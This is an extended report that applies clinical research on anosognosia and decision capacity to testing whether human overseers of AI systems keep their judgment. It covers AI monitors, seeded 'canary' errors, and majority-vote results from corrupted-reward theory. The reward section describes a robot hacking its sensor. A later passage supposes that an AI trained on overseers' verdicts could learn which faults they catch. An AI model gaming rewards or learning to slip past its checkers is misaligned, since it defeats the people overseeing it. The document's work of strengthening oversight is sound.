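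Caregiver burden may predict reported impairment because a person who really is struggling at home creates more work for whoever looks after them, and cognitive tests may not pick up that struggle. Simone and colleagues lean towards another explanation, that tired informants exaggerate. *Detecting Anosognosia from the Prodromal Stage of Alzheimer's Disease* offers some support for the first explanation. It used a discrepancy score to distinguish patients from healthy people, and did at least as well when it added the caregiver's burden, which should not have helped if burden were only a source of bias. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, rose from 0.88 to 0.94, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

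A much larger study leaves the same question open. *Dyadic influences on awareness of condition in people with dementia* (Alexander, Martyr and colleagues, 2023) used data from IDEAL, a British research programme on living with dementia, and included 1,038 people with mild to moderate dementia who lived with a spouse or partner. Both members of each couple marked which of nine common difficulties the person with dementia had. The most common total was 9 among caregivers and 3 among the people with dementia. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, caregivers' totals had no detectable relation to the person's score on a cognitive test. Caregivers under more stress reported more difficulties. Caregivers' totals also matched their answers on two other questionnaires about the person, but this shows only that the caregivers were consistent.

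The caregivers' expectations may also have affected their answers. They reported fewer difficulties in partners over 80, and Alexander and colleagues suggest that the caregivers might have expected less of someone that age. If so, they were judging their partners against their own expectations, and two informants with different expectations could describe the same person differently.

The gap can also widen over time for reasons unrelated to awareness. *Trajectories of cognitive and perceived functional decline in people with dementia*, also based on IDEAL, found that people's ratings of their own everyday abilities changed in line with their cognition, while informants reported increasingly more difficulty than cognition would suggest. Either everyday abilities declined faster than cognition, or informants increasingly overestimated the difficulty. If informants overestimated it, a rising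 discrepancy score would wrongly suggest that the patients were losing awareness.

The way to settle such doubts is to watch what the person can do. Bressan, Vale and Speciali (2007), in *The daily life of patients with dementia*, did this with 25 patients in Brazil. One examiner watched and scored patients as they shopped, handled money, made coffee and prepared a salad in two hospital rooms, while another asked their caregivers about the same activities. On a scale where 30 is the worst possible score, the average was 24.8 from caregivers' answers and 16.0 from observation. For one patient, the caregiver's answers added up to 21 and the observing examiner gave a score of 2.

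Bressan and colleagues suggest that most caregivers do things for the patient instead of with them, so they no longer see what the patient can do. This is plausible, but a hospital test also differs from daily life. Someone who can make coffee when the pot, filter and powder are laid out might never manage it at home. The direction of the bias also varies. The researchers note that caregivers in American and European studies tended to overestimate what patients could do, so an organisation can't correct every informant's report by a fixed amount.

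Informants' reports can still be useful. Cacciamani and colleagues cite a study in which informants' ratings predicted actual cognitive decline better than chance, even when the informant lived elsewhere or spoke to the patient less than daily. But *Comparison between subjective and objective evaluations of self-care performance in elderly inpatients* found that neither patients' nor caregivers' reports matched what 55 elderly patients could do when tested, so an informant's report needs checking just as the patient's does.

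### People who could observe an overseer

An organisation could copy the AQ-D almost directly. An overseer and a colleague would separately rate how often the overseer misses errors that a careful reviewer would catch, or accepts an explanation without checking it. The scores would be calculated the same way, but the new form would need its own cut-offs because the AQ-D's come from people with dementia.

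Colleagues' reports on an overseer could also be biased, as caregivers' reports on patients can be. A colleague who has to repair whatever the overseer lets through might be as worn down as a caregiver and rate the overseer too harshly. One who is waiting for approvals might think a careful overseer too strict. A colleague who quietly rechecks everything may never find out what the overseer would have caught alone, just as a caregiver who always makes the coffee may not find out whether the patient still can.

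One advantage of oversight over the clinic is that the work can be kept. A caregiver has to remember how a patient has been coping, but an organisation can save the AI system's outputs and the overseer's verdicts, then ask someone else to judge the same outputs without seeing those verdicts. The observer then reports on the work and relies less on a general impression of the overseer.

The most useful observers would be unexposed overseers, meaning people who have had no previous contact with the AI system or its outputs. Working with the system cannot have shifted their standard, even if it has shifted the first overseer's. Suppose an experienced overseer accepts 90 of 100 outputs and an unexposed one accepts 75. The gap of 15 might mean that the experienced overseer has become lenient, or that the unexposed one is rejecting sound work because it looks unfamiliar. The latter would be another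 form of the caregiver's error b.

An organisation could separate these more easily if it had compared the two people before either used the system. If they already differed by 5 on similar outputs, only the other 10 would need explaining. This still assumes that nothing else, such as workload or training, changed for just one of them.

Two practical difficulties remain. People who have avoided AI may differ from those who use it, and in Beck and colleagues' experiment, sceptics rejected more correct figures than enthusiasts did. Unexposed overseers also gain exposure with every batch of outputs they review, so an organisation would have to record each person's exposure and keep bringing in new people. This will get harder as more people use AI elsewhere at work.

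Outside auditors have less of a stake in daily output, and they can compare overseers across organisations. But they may see only what the organisation chooses to show. An auditor shown only overall accuracy, for example, could easily approve of the lenient overseer described earlier, whose accuracy rose while the number of missed faults nearly doubled. Auditors who use AI tools in their work are also less independent than they appear.

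### AI monitors as observers

An AI monitor, a system that checks the work of another system or a person, could review every decision an overseer makes, while people could review only a sample. The usefulness of its opinion would depend on the kind of decision. A monitor can run a program to see if it works, but many of the most important decisions have no such test.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, examined one hard case, judging proposals for AI safety research. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals. Researchers in groups of four scored them alone from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. To estimate how much experts agree, Baig and colleagues compared the preferences of the two pairs in each group, which had held separate discussions.

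The experts also found this hard, agreeing only 53% of the time before discussion. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only preferences in which they were strongly confident. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others happened because somebody had misread the text. Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, which left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate human agreement at 77%.

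The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the experts preferred in 60% of the 92 pairs. Nearly all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, and with so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it matched the experts' choice on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it.

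Baig and colleagues also note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of multi-step tasks. General ability does not seem to ensure this kind of judgment.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the scores. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, so a model that avoided a mistake common among safety researchers would lose marks. Even so, an organisation has little reason to trust a monitor to assess an overseer's research judgment when the monitor matches experts hardly more often than chance.

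A monitor could also look inside an AI system instead of judging its outputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains two models. The first describes a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, in ordinary words. The second reconstructs the activations from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description has probably kept much of the information.

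Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that this indirect test is necessary because nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description against the right answer. Even so, the tool's descriptions helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

A monitor built on such descriptions might reveal something about the AI system that an overseer missed. But it would observe the system and not the overseer, so only a pattern of such misses would suggest that the overseer had changed.

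### How many observers are enough

Since any one observer can be wrong, an organisation might collect several reports and go with the majority. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) identifies when a similar approach works for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect rewards. The paper distinguishes the true reward of a state, meaning a situation the agent can be in, from the reward the agent observes there, and calls the state corrupt if the two differ. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the highest possible reward.

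Everitt and colleagues first show that an agent can't solve the problem without some assumption about the corruption. Without one, the robot can't tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Every possible world has a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same things. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. They measure failure by regret, the gap between what an agent earns and what it could have earned if it had known which world it was in. Every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

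Limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve this by itself. Suppose 100 states might be corrupt but only two are. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent could explore all 100, settle on the one that looks best, and earn 0.01 at each step when it could have earned 1. Even an agent that allows for corruption can fail this way, because it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the state is corrupt, no other observation contradicts the reward observed there.

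They therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can also learn about the reward of another. A person might, for instance, carefully evaluate a situation that the agent is not in at the time. Let q be the largest number of states that could be corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either

- from at least one state that it knows to be uncorrupted, or
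- from more than 2q states.

The second condition works by majority vote. Out of 2q + 1 observations, at most q are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right, and all the right ones agree. Once the agent has learned the true rewards, it can act on them, and its average regret per step falls toward zero.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, s₁ and s₂, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. In the table, each bracket lists the reward of s₁ and then the reward of s₂, and a question mark means the agent cannot see that reward.

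| Type of feedback | Seen from s₁ | Seen from s₂ | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both observations false. If the truth is (0, 0), only s₂ is corrupt, and if it is (1, 1), only s₁ is. With decoupled feedback, both states give the same pair of values, which must be correct because any other pair would make both states corrupt. If the two observations had conflicted, the agent would have needed a third.

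By analogy, each output has a true quality, and each observer reports on it. An observer whose skill or standard has shifted counts as corrupt. If at most two observers have shifted, then q = 2 and the organisation needs five observers, so that the other three can outvote those two even if both are wrong about an output. With four observers, the vote could be tied. If the first three agree, the organisation can stop there, because at least one of them has not shifted. If it knows that a particular observer is unaffected, it can rely on that observer's reports without a vote.

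This is only an analogy. Everitt and colleagues intended their assumption for faulty sensors, where corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is observing. They say human misjudgments are probably better analysed under other assumptions. An overseer might still judge code well after becoming too easily impressed by prose, so q could differ for each kind of output.

The theorem also assumes that uncorrupted observations are always right, but even people whose judgment has not shifted make mistakes. Suppose that two of five observers have shifted and are wrong about a certain kind of output, while the other three are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right only when all three are. The probability of this is 0.9³, or about 73%, which is worse than asking any one of the three alone. With seven observers, still including two who have shifted,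 at least four of the other five must be right, which happens about 92% of the time. An organisation that relies on a vote may therefore need several more people than the theorem suggests.

### When counting observers fails

More observers do not help if the same thing has affected all of them. Everitt and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. A team that has used the same AI system for a year may be in the second kind of world. Its members could agree perfectly because they have all come to accept the same faults, just as Schroeder and colleagues' annotators agreed more once they had all seen the same suggestions. AI monitors might accept these faults too, especially if their developers trained them on the team's ratings. Two reports that rest on one source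 should count as one, as with the clinician who interviews the caregiver.

The vote also depends on there being a right answer. Suppose three of five observers prefer brief answers, the other two prefer thorough ones, and none of them has changed. The vote would make the two look mistaken, when it shows only which preference is more common on the panel. Discussion can help, as it did for the experts in TASTE, by clearing up disagreements that arose because someone misread the text. Any disagreement that remains may be a real difference in values, which a larger panel would not resolve.

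Perhaps the hardest problem in practice is knowing q. If an organisation assumes that at most two of its five observers have shifted, but three have, the majority will endorse the shifted standard and the two who kept the old one will appear to be the ones who shifted. The vote is three to two in either case, so the organisation can't tell from it which group has changed and needs other evidence to set the limit.

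Exposure records could give a rough upper limit on how many observers have changed through using the system. If three of five observers have never used it, at most two can have changed this way, though the other three may have changed for some other reason. If all five have used it, the organisation will have to test them on outputs whose faults it already knows.

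## Comparing self-assessment with tested performance

Doctors can do without an informant if they compare what patients think they can do with what they actually do in a test. The patient hears what the test involves and predicts a score, takes the test, and then estimates how it went. Suppose a woman with memory trouble is about to hear a list of 15 words. She predicts that she will recall 10, recalls 4, and afterwards estimates that she recalled 6. Her two gaps are

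prediction gap = predicted score − actual score = 10 − 4 = 6

estimate gap = estimated score − actual score = 6 − 4 = 2

The prediction gap reflects what she believed about her memory beforehand, and the estimate gap reflects how much of the failure she missed as it happened. Healthy people misjudge themselves too, so researchers give them the same test and compare the gaps. If healthy people her age overpredicted by 2 words on average, her overprediction of 6 words would exceed the average by only 4.

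In *Metacognitive Theory and Assessment in Dementia*, Cosentino and Stern (2005) preferred tests of this kind to discrepancy scores, partly because caregivers' reports may be biased. They cite a study in which 60% of people with mild cognitive impairment, often an early stage of Alzheimer's disease, were poorly aware of their memory loss. This is strange, because the diagnosis requires people to complain about their memory. An organisation that relies on its overseers to report problems with their own judgment may detect those problems just as unreliably.

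Cosentino and Stern wanted researchers to ask about each item separately. In a judgment-of-learning task, patients study items and rate how likely they are to recall each one later. In a feeling-of-knowing task, patients who have failed to recall an item rate how likely they are to recognise it when they see it. Researchers then check whether patients did better on the items they had rated higher. In healthy people, both kinds of rating predict memory reliably.

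Unlike a predicted total, ratings of individual items can show whether patients know which items they are more likely to forget. Suppose two patients will each recall 4 items out of 10. One rates the chance of recalling each item at 90%. The other gives 95% to the 4 items they will recall and 85% to the 6 they will forget. Both are badly overconfident, but the second patient can tell which items are less certain. An overseer with that ability could pass doubtful outputs to a colleague, but one who felt equally sure about everything wouldn't know which outputs to pass on.

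### Corrections that do not last

Telling people that a test has shown them to be wrong about themselves may not correct their self-assessment for long. The *Acta Neuropsychiatrica* study that Lenzoni and colleagues relied on tested 23 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 30 healthy adults. The patients' predictions improved right after the task but reverted within an hour, so a doctor who asked only at the end of the session would have thought they had gained insight. With patients like these, someone has to repeat the feedback each time a decision depends on it, or give the decision to a person who remembers the result.

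Overseers with healthy memories are unlikely to forget a test result within the hour. They might still not act on it, but some evidence from learners is encouraging. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people worked on fraction problems in an online experiment. Most practised with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between problems, some of this group saw a message describing how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. This feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer and raised their odds of success in a later unaided test by about half. Offering people more points for doing the work themselves had no detectable effect on either.

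But participants who had received feedback predicted their test scores no more accurately than the rest, and participants in every group underestimated their scores. The test also came soon after the practice, so the benefit might not have lasted. An organisation could reasonably use feedback to change how its overseers work with AI, but it would still have to test them.

### How AI users judge themselves

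*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested AI users with a procedure very close to the clinical one. In the study, 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, participants predicted that they would solve 15.96 problems, solved 12.98, and afterwards estimated that they had solved 16.50. ChatGPT alone solved slightly more than they did.

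So taking the test had not made their self-assessments more accurate, though it did for the Alzheimer's patients for a while. This difference is probably due more to the tasks than to the people. Someone who can't recall a word usually notices, but a wrong answer to a logic problem feels much like a right one. Similarly, an overseer who misses a fault feels much like one who has correctly found none.

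Fernandes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 452 people, some of whom worked without AI. This time they promised everyone a bonus for estimating their own score accurately.

| Group | Problems solved, of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Second experiment, alone | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

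People who worked without AI overestimated themselves by just as much. The research later appeared in a journal as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, a fair description because AI raised people's scores but left their overestimates about the same. Other accounts go further than the results allow. The title of Aalto University's account, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, attributes the overestimate to AI. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) treats the research as the most direct evidence that AI can make people worse at judging their own performance, though Koch warns that the evidence covers few kinds of task. The first experiment pointed that way, because its participants overestimated themselves more than an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had worked without AI. The difference disappeared once Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison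 group. Doctors who studied patients without a healthy comparison group could likewise attribute ordinary overconfidence to an illness.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, AI users averaged about 86 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same AI user, the right one would have the higher rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For people working alone, the figure was 61%. An organisation that rechecks only the decisions its overseers feel unsure about would therefore miss many errors. People who said they had good technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

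People may also misjudge how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Americans simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, with a chatbot just below the answer box. Participants used it for 47% of the tasks. A separate group, who only read the tasks, chose AI for 33%. Because different people made the predictions, the gap between these averages does not show that any particular person was wrong. The second group was also asked how they would *prefer* to do each task, and a chatbot on the page is probably more tempting than an imaginary one. Even so, software logs are a safer source than an overseer's memory for measuring how much exposure to AI the overseer has had.

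In the same research, people made a much larger error about time. They expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. They estimated their time alone fairly accurately, but expected a task to take 43 seconds with AI when it took 86. Using AI did not correct the mistake. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let them all choose whether to use AI. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who worked alone finished about 7 seconds sooner.

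Experienced programmers had made a similar mistake with much longer tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. The researchers calculated the slowdown from times the developers had recorded themselves, so the developers already had much of the evidence against their estimate. However, each developer did only about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, so a 19% difference would be hard to notice without calculating it.

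METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial that found the slowdown, started another in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results are also compatible with a small slowdown, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Anyone who wants to test overseers without AI can expect the same problem, and the people who refuse may well be the ones who depend on it most.

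Knowing about the original error may make people more careful. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. METR suspects that the staff had the earlier trial in mind, but they may have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. Nobody measured the respondents' output, so it is unclear whose estimates were most accurate.

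None of these experiments tested people on checking AI outputs, but they suggest that overseers' sense of how well they are doing is poor evidence of their actual performance, whether or not AI has impaired their judgment.

### Seeded errors

An organisation can directly test how well an overseer checks an AI's work by placing known faults among the real outputs and counting how many the overseer catches. Airports test X-ray screeners this way. Software adds a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it.

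Clinicians sometimes do something similar with questionnaires. In *Anosognosia for prospective and retrospective memory deficits*, Chapman, Beschin and colleagues scattered six check questions with obvious answers through a questionnaire for people with memory loss after a brain injury. Three of the right answers were at one end of the scale and three at the other, to catch patients who misunderstood the questions, repeated the same answer or could not attend to one side of the page. If a patient got any check question wrong, the researchers treated that patient's whole questionnaire as unreliable. They also found more patients were unaware of trouble remembering things they had to do (29%) than of trouble remembering the past (18%). Overseers' awareness might be just as uneven, so testing it on one kind of output would reveal little about their awareness on others.

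In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting errors, which they call canaries, for supervisors of AI agents to catch. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. An organisation could give overseers who miss canaries a break, different work or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested these measures. But a count of missed errors does not depend on overseers' opinions of their own judgment, so it can still work when that judgment is getting worse.

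The seeded errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. Schroeder and colleagues' attention checks, for instance, were too easy to reveal the shift in the annotators' labels. The organisation also needs to include outputs it knows are sound. Otherwise an overseer could catch every seeded error by rejecting everything, and nobody could calculate sensitivity and criterion to tell lost skill from leniency. Someone also has to remove every seeded error the overseer misses, so that none remain in the real work.

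The clinical procedure is easy to add to a test with seeded errors. Overseers could predict beforehand how many of 20 seeded errors they will catch, and estimate afterwards how many they caught. Someone who predicts 18, catches 13 and still estimates 17 has a problem with checking and doesn't know it. A colleague who predicts 13 and catches 13 checks no better, but is much more likely to ask for help.

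### How many misses should raise an alarm

Even a good overseer will miss a few seeded errors, so the organisation has to decide how many misses are too many. Suppose an overseer normally catches 90% of faults. The organisation seeds 20 errors and raises an alarm if the overseer misses five or more. Let p be the chance of missing any one error, and assume that it is the same for every error and that the misses are independent. The probability of exactly k misses is then

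P(k) = C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of 20. With p = 0.1, the probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four misses are about 12%, 27%, 29%, 19% and 9%. These add up to 96%, which leaves a 4% chance of an alarm although nothing has changed. If the overseer has declined and now catches only 70%, then p = 0.3 and the chance of an alarm is about 76%. The test would overlook even this large decline about one time in four.

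The table gives the chance of an alarm under different rules.

| Errors seeded | Misses that raise an alarm | Overseer still catches 90% | Now catches 80% | Now catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or more | 13% | 59% | 89% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 37% | 76% |
| 20 | 6 or more | 1% | 20% | 58% |
| 40 | 8 or more | 4% | 56% | 94% |

An overseer who now catches 80% of faults misses twice as many as before, yet the original rule detects this decline only 37% of the time. Lowering the threshold to four misses would detect more declines but would also triple the false alarms. Detecting more declines without more false alarms requires seeding more errors, which takes more of the overseer's time.

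Small false-alarm rates also add up. An overseer whose performance never changes and who takes the 20-error test every month has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If an organisation tests 100 overseers, five of whom have declined to 70%, it can expect about four correct alarms and four false ones. It would therefore make more sense to respond to an alarm with a second test than to take the person off the job. If the organisation acts only after two alarms in a row, it will wrongly act on about 1 unchanged overseer in 500, but catch a decline to 70% only 58% of the time.

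All of this assumes that the organisation knows the overseer's normal rate, which it may not. An overseer who catches 18 of 20 errors in a first test might have a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If the true rate was 85%, the chance of a false alarm is 17% rather than 4%. So the first measurement needs far more than 20 errors, and the organisation should ideally take it before the overseer starts using the system. The independence assumption also fails if several seeded errors depend on the same obscure rule, because an overseer who doesn't know the rule will miss them all. Five misses may then reflect one gap in knowledge.

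### Review times and override rates

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching how overseers behave during ordinary work, which requires no planted faults. They would track review time, because attention may be slipping if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if reviews don't get longer when the AI system's work becomes more complex. The override rate, meaning how often the overseer disagrees with the system, could show whether the overseer has begun to accept whatever the system proposes. They would also track whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

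These measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Reviews may get shorter because the overseer has learned where to look. They can also get longer without getting more independent, as happened with Schroeder and colleagues' annotators, who took more time when they had AI suggestions.

The override rate is ambiguous too, as the signal detection example shows. With 50 faulty outputs in 1,000, the overseer at the start rejects 194 outputs. The lenient overseer rejects only about 101, so a falling override rate would reveal the leniency, although the rate would also fall somewhat if the AI system improved. But the overseer who has lost skill rejects about 329, because they wrongly reject so many sound outputs. A manager watching for a drop in overrides would probably take this person for the most vigilant of the three.

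Mitchell and colleagues also propose something that may be more informative, which is for overseers to record their own verdict before they see the AI system's recommendation. The main purpose is to prevent anchoring, but it also produces a record of each person's unaided judgment on real work. The organisation could have someone else re-examine a sample of these verdicts and compare them with the ones the overseer gave after seeing the recommendation. This takes more time than logging clicks, and it won't work when the overseer has to judge the AI system's output itself.

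Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data for performance reviews. That would be unfair to people who had agreed to it as a safety measure. It would also make the data less reliable because, by Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. Overseers who know that short reviews look bad can leave a file open while they do something else. If their managers expect overrides, they can reject a few harmless outputs each week. Seeded errors are harder to game, but overseers may learn to recognise them or warn each other when a test is on. An AI system trained on overseers' verdicts might also learn which faults the overseers catch.

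Using the results only to offer rest, practice or a second reviewer would reduce the incentive to cheat but not eliminate it, since few people want to hear that they need retraining.

### Faults without an answer key

Testers can seed only faults that someone already knows about. Past outputs are the obvious source, but they supply only the faults that some reviewer caught, so overseers will probably do better on the test than on real work. The collection also goes out of date as AI systems change. An overseer could keep catching 90% of last year's faults while missing most of the new kinds, and their test score would not drop. Outside specialists who spend days on a single output might find some of the faults that ordinary review misses, but nobody can be sure they have found them all.

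Overseers are also harder to test when people disagree about what counts as a fault. Anyone would call a program faulty if it deleted the wrong file, but raters comparing two replies to a grieving person may reasonably disagree about whether the franker one is honest or cruel. An answer key would only record the opinion of whoever wrote it. The organisation can still seed outputs that nearly everyone would reject, such as a reply that reveals someone's medical records, to check that overseers still notice the worst cases. For contested cases, it could show overseers an output they judged a year ago and see whether their verdict changes. If it does, their standard may have slipped, or they may have thought harder and changed their minds for good reasons.

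## Assessing capacity to make a particular decision

Tests with known faults show how well an overseer usually checks, but not whether the overseer understands the current output or has good reasons for accepting it. Doctors have a similar problem when a patient agrees to or refuses an operation. They need to know whether the patient can make this decision now, so they ask the patient to explain the decision.

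### Four abilities

In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso reviewed the standards that American law applied to patients who consent to treatment or refuse it. They found four abilities behind these standards:

- Understanding means grasping what the doctor has explained about the illness and the treatment.
- Appreciation means recognising that this information applies to oneself.
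- Reasoning means comparing the options and thinking through their consequences.
- Expressing a choice means stating a decision clearly and keeping to it long enough for someone to act on it.

A person can have some of these abilities and lack others. After a stroke that damages speech, a patient might understand everything the doctor explains but be unable to answer. A patient in a manic episode might state a choice clearly and then state the opposite one a few hours later.

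Grisso and Appelbaum later turned the four abilities into an interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. The clinician describes the patient's condition, the recommended treatment, its benefits and risks, and the alternatives, then asks the patient to restate this in their own words. Next the clinician asks whether the patient believes that the description fits them and that the treatment might help. The patient then chooses, explains the choice, and compares it with the other options. According to *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, the clinician looks for consequences the patient has worked out beyond those the clinician mentioned. Each answer scores 2 if adequate, 1 if partly adequate, and 0 if inadequate.

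The table shows the range of each section and the average scores of 76 people with Alzheimer's disease, from *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*.

| Section | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0–6 | 3.5 |
| Appreciation | 0–4 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning | 0–8 | 3.7 |
| Expressing a choice | 0–2 | 1.8 |

Nearly everyone could state a choice, but the average score for explaining the treatment's benefits and risks was only 0.7 out of 2. A doctor who took a clear "yes" as sufficient would have accepted consent from many people who could not explain what they were agreeing to.

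Researchers have proposed cut-off scores for the interview, but *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* states that the manual gives neither a threshold nor a total score. Adding up the sections could hide a single failure that makes a patient's decision unsafe. For example, a man might score 6 for understanding, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice, but 0 for appreciation because he is certain that he isn't ill. His total would be 16 out of 20. A woman who scores 4, 5, 2 and 3 on the same sections would total only 14, although she knows that she is ill and has roughly followed the explanation.

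How much ability a patient needs also depends on the decision. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in the 1980s that doctors should require more ability when a choice is more dangerous. On this view, the same patient could be capable of accepting a safe and effective treatment but incapable of refusing it. Critics found that result absurd, since the patient has to understand the same facts either way. Buchanan and Brock could reply that, although the facts are the same, a mistaken refusal would do more harm than a mistaken acceptance.

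### The Mental Capacity Act

The law in England and Wales uses a similar but simpler test. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity to make a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision.

The test applies to one decision at one time. A woman with dementia might be able to decide who visits her but not whether to sell her house, though she might manage that too on a good morning. Under the Act, she can have capacity even if she retains the relevant information only briefly. So someone with Alzheimer's disease might be able to make a decision during a conversation but need to have the same conversation again the next day.

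The Act also protects people from assessors who are too quick to intervene. It presumes that everyone has capacity unless somebody shows, on the balance of probabilities, that they lack it. Before concluding that a person can't decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them decide. An unwise decision is not enough to show that a person lacks capacity.

The Act's list does not include appreciation. An English judge had included something similar in a 1994 ruling, asking whether the patient could take in, believe and weigh the information. Parliament left out belief, so assessors now usually have to treat a patient's denial of illness as a failure to understand or use the information.

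### Whether assessors agree

Neither test would be worth much if the verdict depended mainly on who did the assessing. Daniel Marson and colleagues (1997) showed five experienced doctors videotapes of people being interviewed about a medical decision and asked whether each person had capacity. The doctors agreed 98% of the time about healthy older people but only 56% of the time about people with mild Alzheimer's disease, for whom their kappa was 0.14, not far above chance.

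The formula for kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two assessors each find 90% of patients capable. If they gave their verdicts at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of patients. If they agree on 91%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, a much weaker result than 91% suggests. Agreement between overseers would need the same correction, because they approve most of what they see.

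Assessors agree more when they use a structured interview. Ruth Cairns and colleagues (2005) had two people separately interview each of 55 psychiatric inpatients, up to a week apart, using the MacCAT-T as a guide. Their verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.82. *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time* reports a kappa above 0.946 for trained psychiatrists using the MacCAT-T and a related tool. But those psychiatrists assessed each patient in a joint interview, so they heard the same answers to the same questions. This ruled out any disagreement caused by one psychiatrist explaining the treatment better than the other.

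The tool probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. Marson and colleagues chose patients with mild dementia, many of whom must have been borderline, whereas a psychiatric ward has more patients who are clearly capable or clearly not. Clinicians can also agree and still be wrong. *The Effects of Brain Tumours upon Medical Decision-Making Capacity* describes structured tools as much more robust than a clinician's appraisal alone, but notes that they still depend on the clinician's subjective view of the answers and that there is no gold standard to check them against. The MacArthur interviews are at least the best supported of their kind, according to a review of 23 instruments cited in *Assessing children’s competence to consent in research by a standardized tool*.

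### Appreciation and lack of insight

Anosognosia affects appreciation most directly. A man who does not know that his left side is paralysed may be able to repeat everything the doctor has told him about strokes, and even explain sensibly why a paralysed person should not live alone on the third floor. His understanding and reasoning are intact, but he still chooses to go home to his third-floor flat because he doesn't believe he is paralysed.

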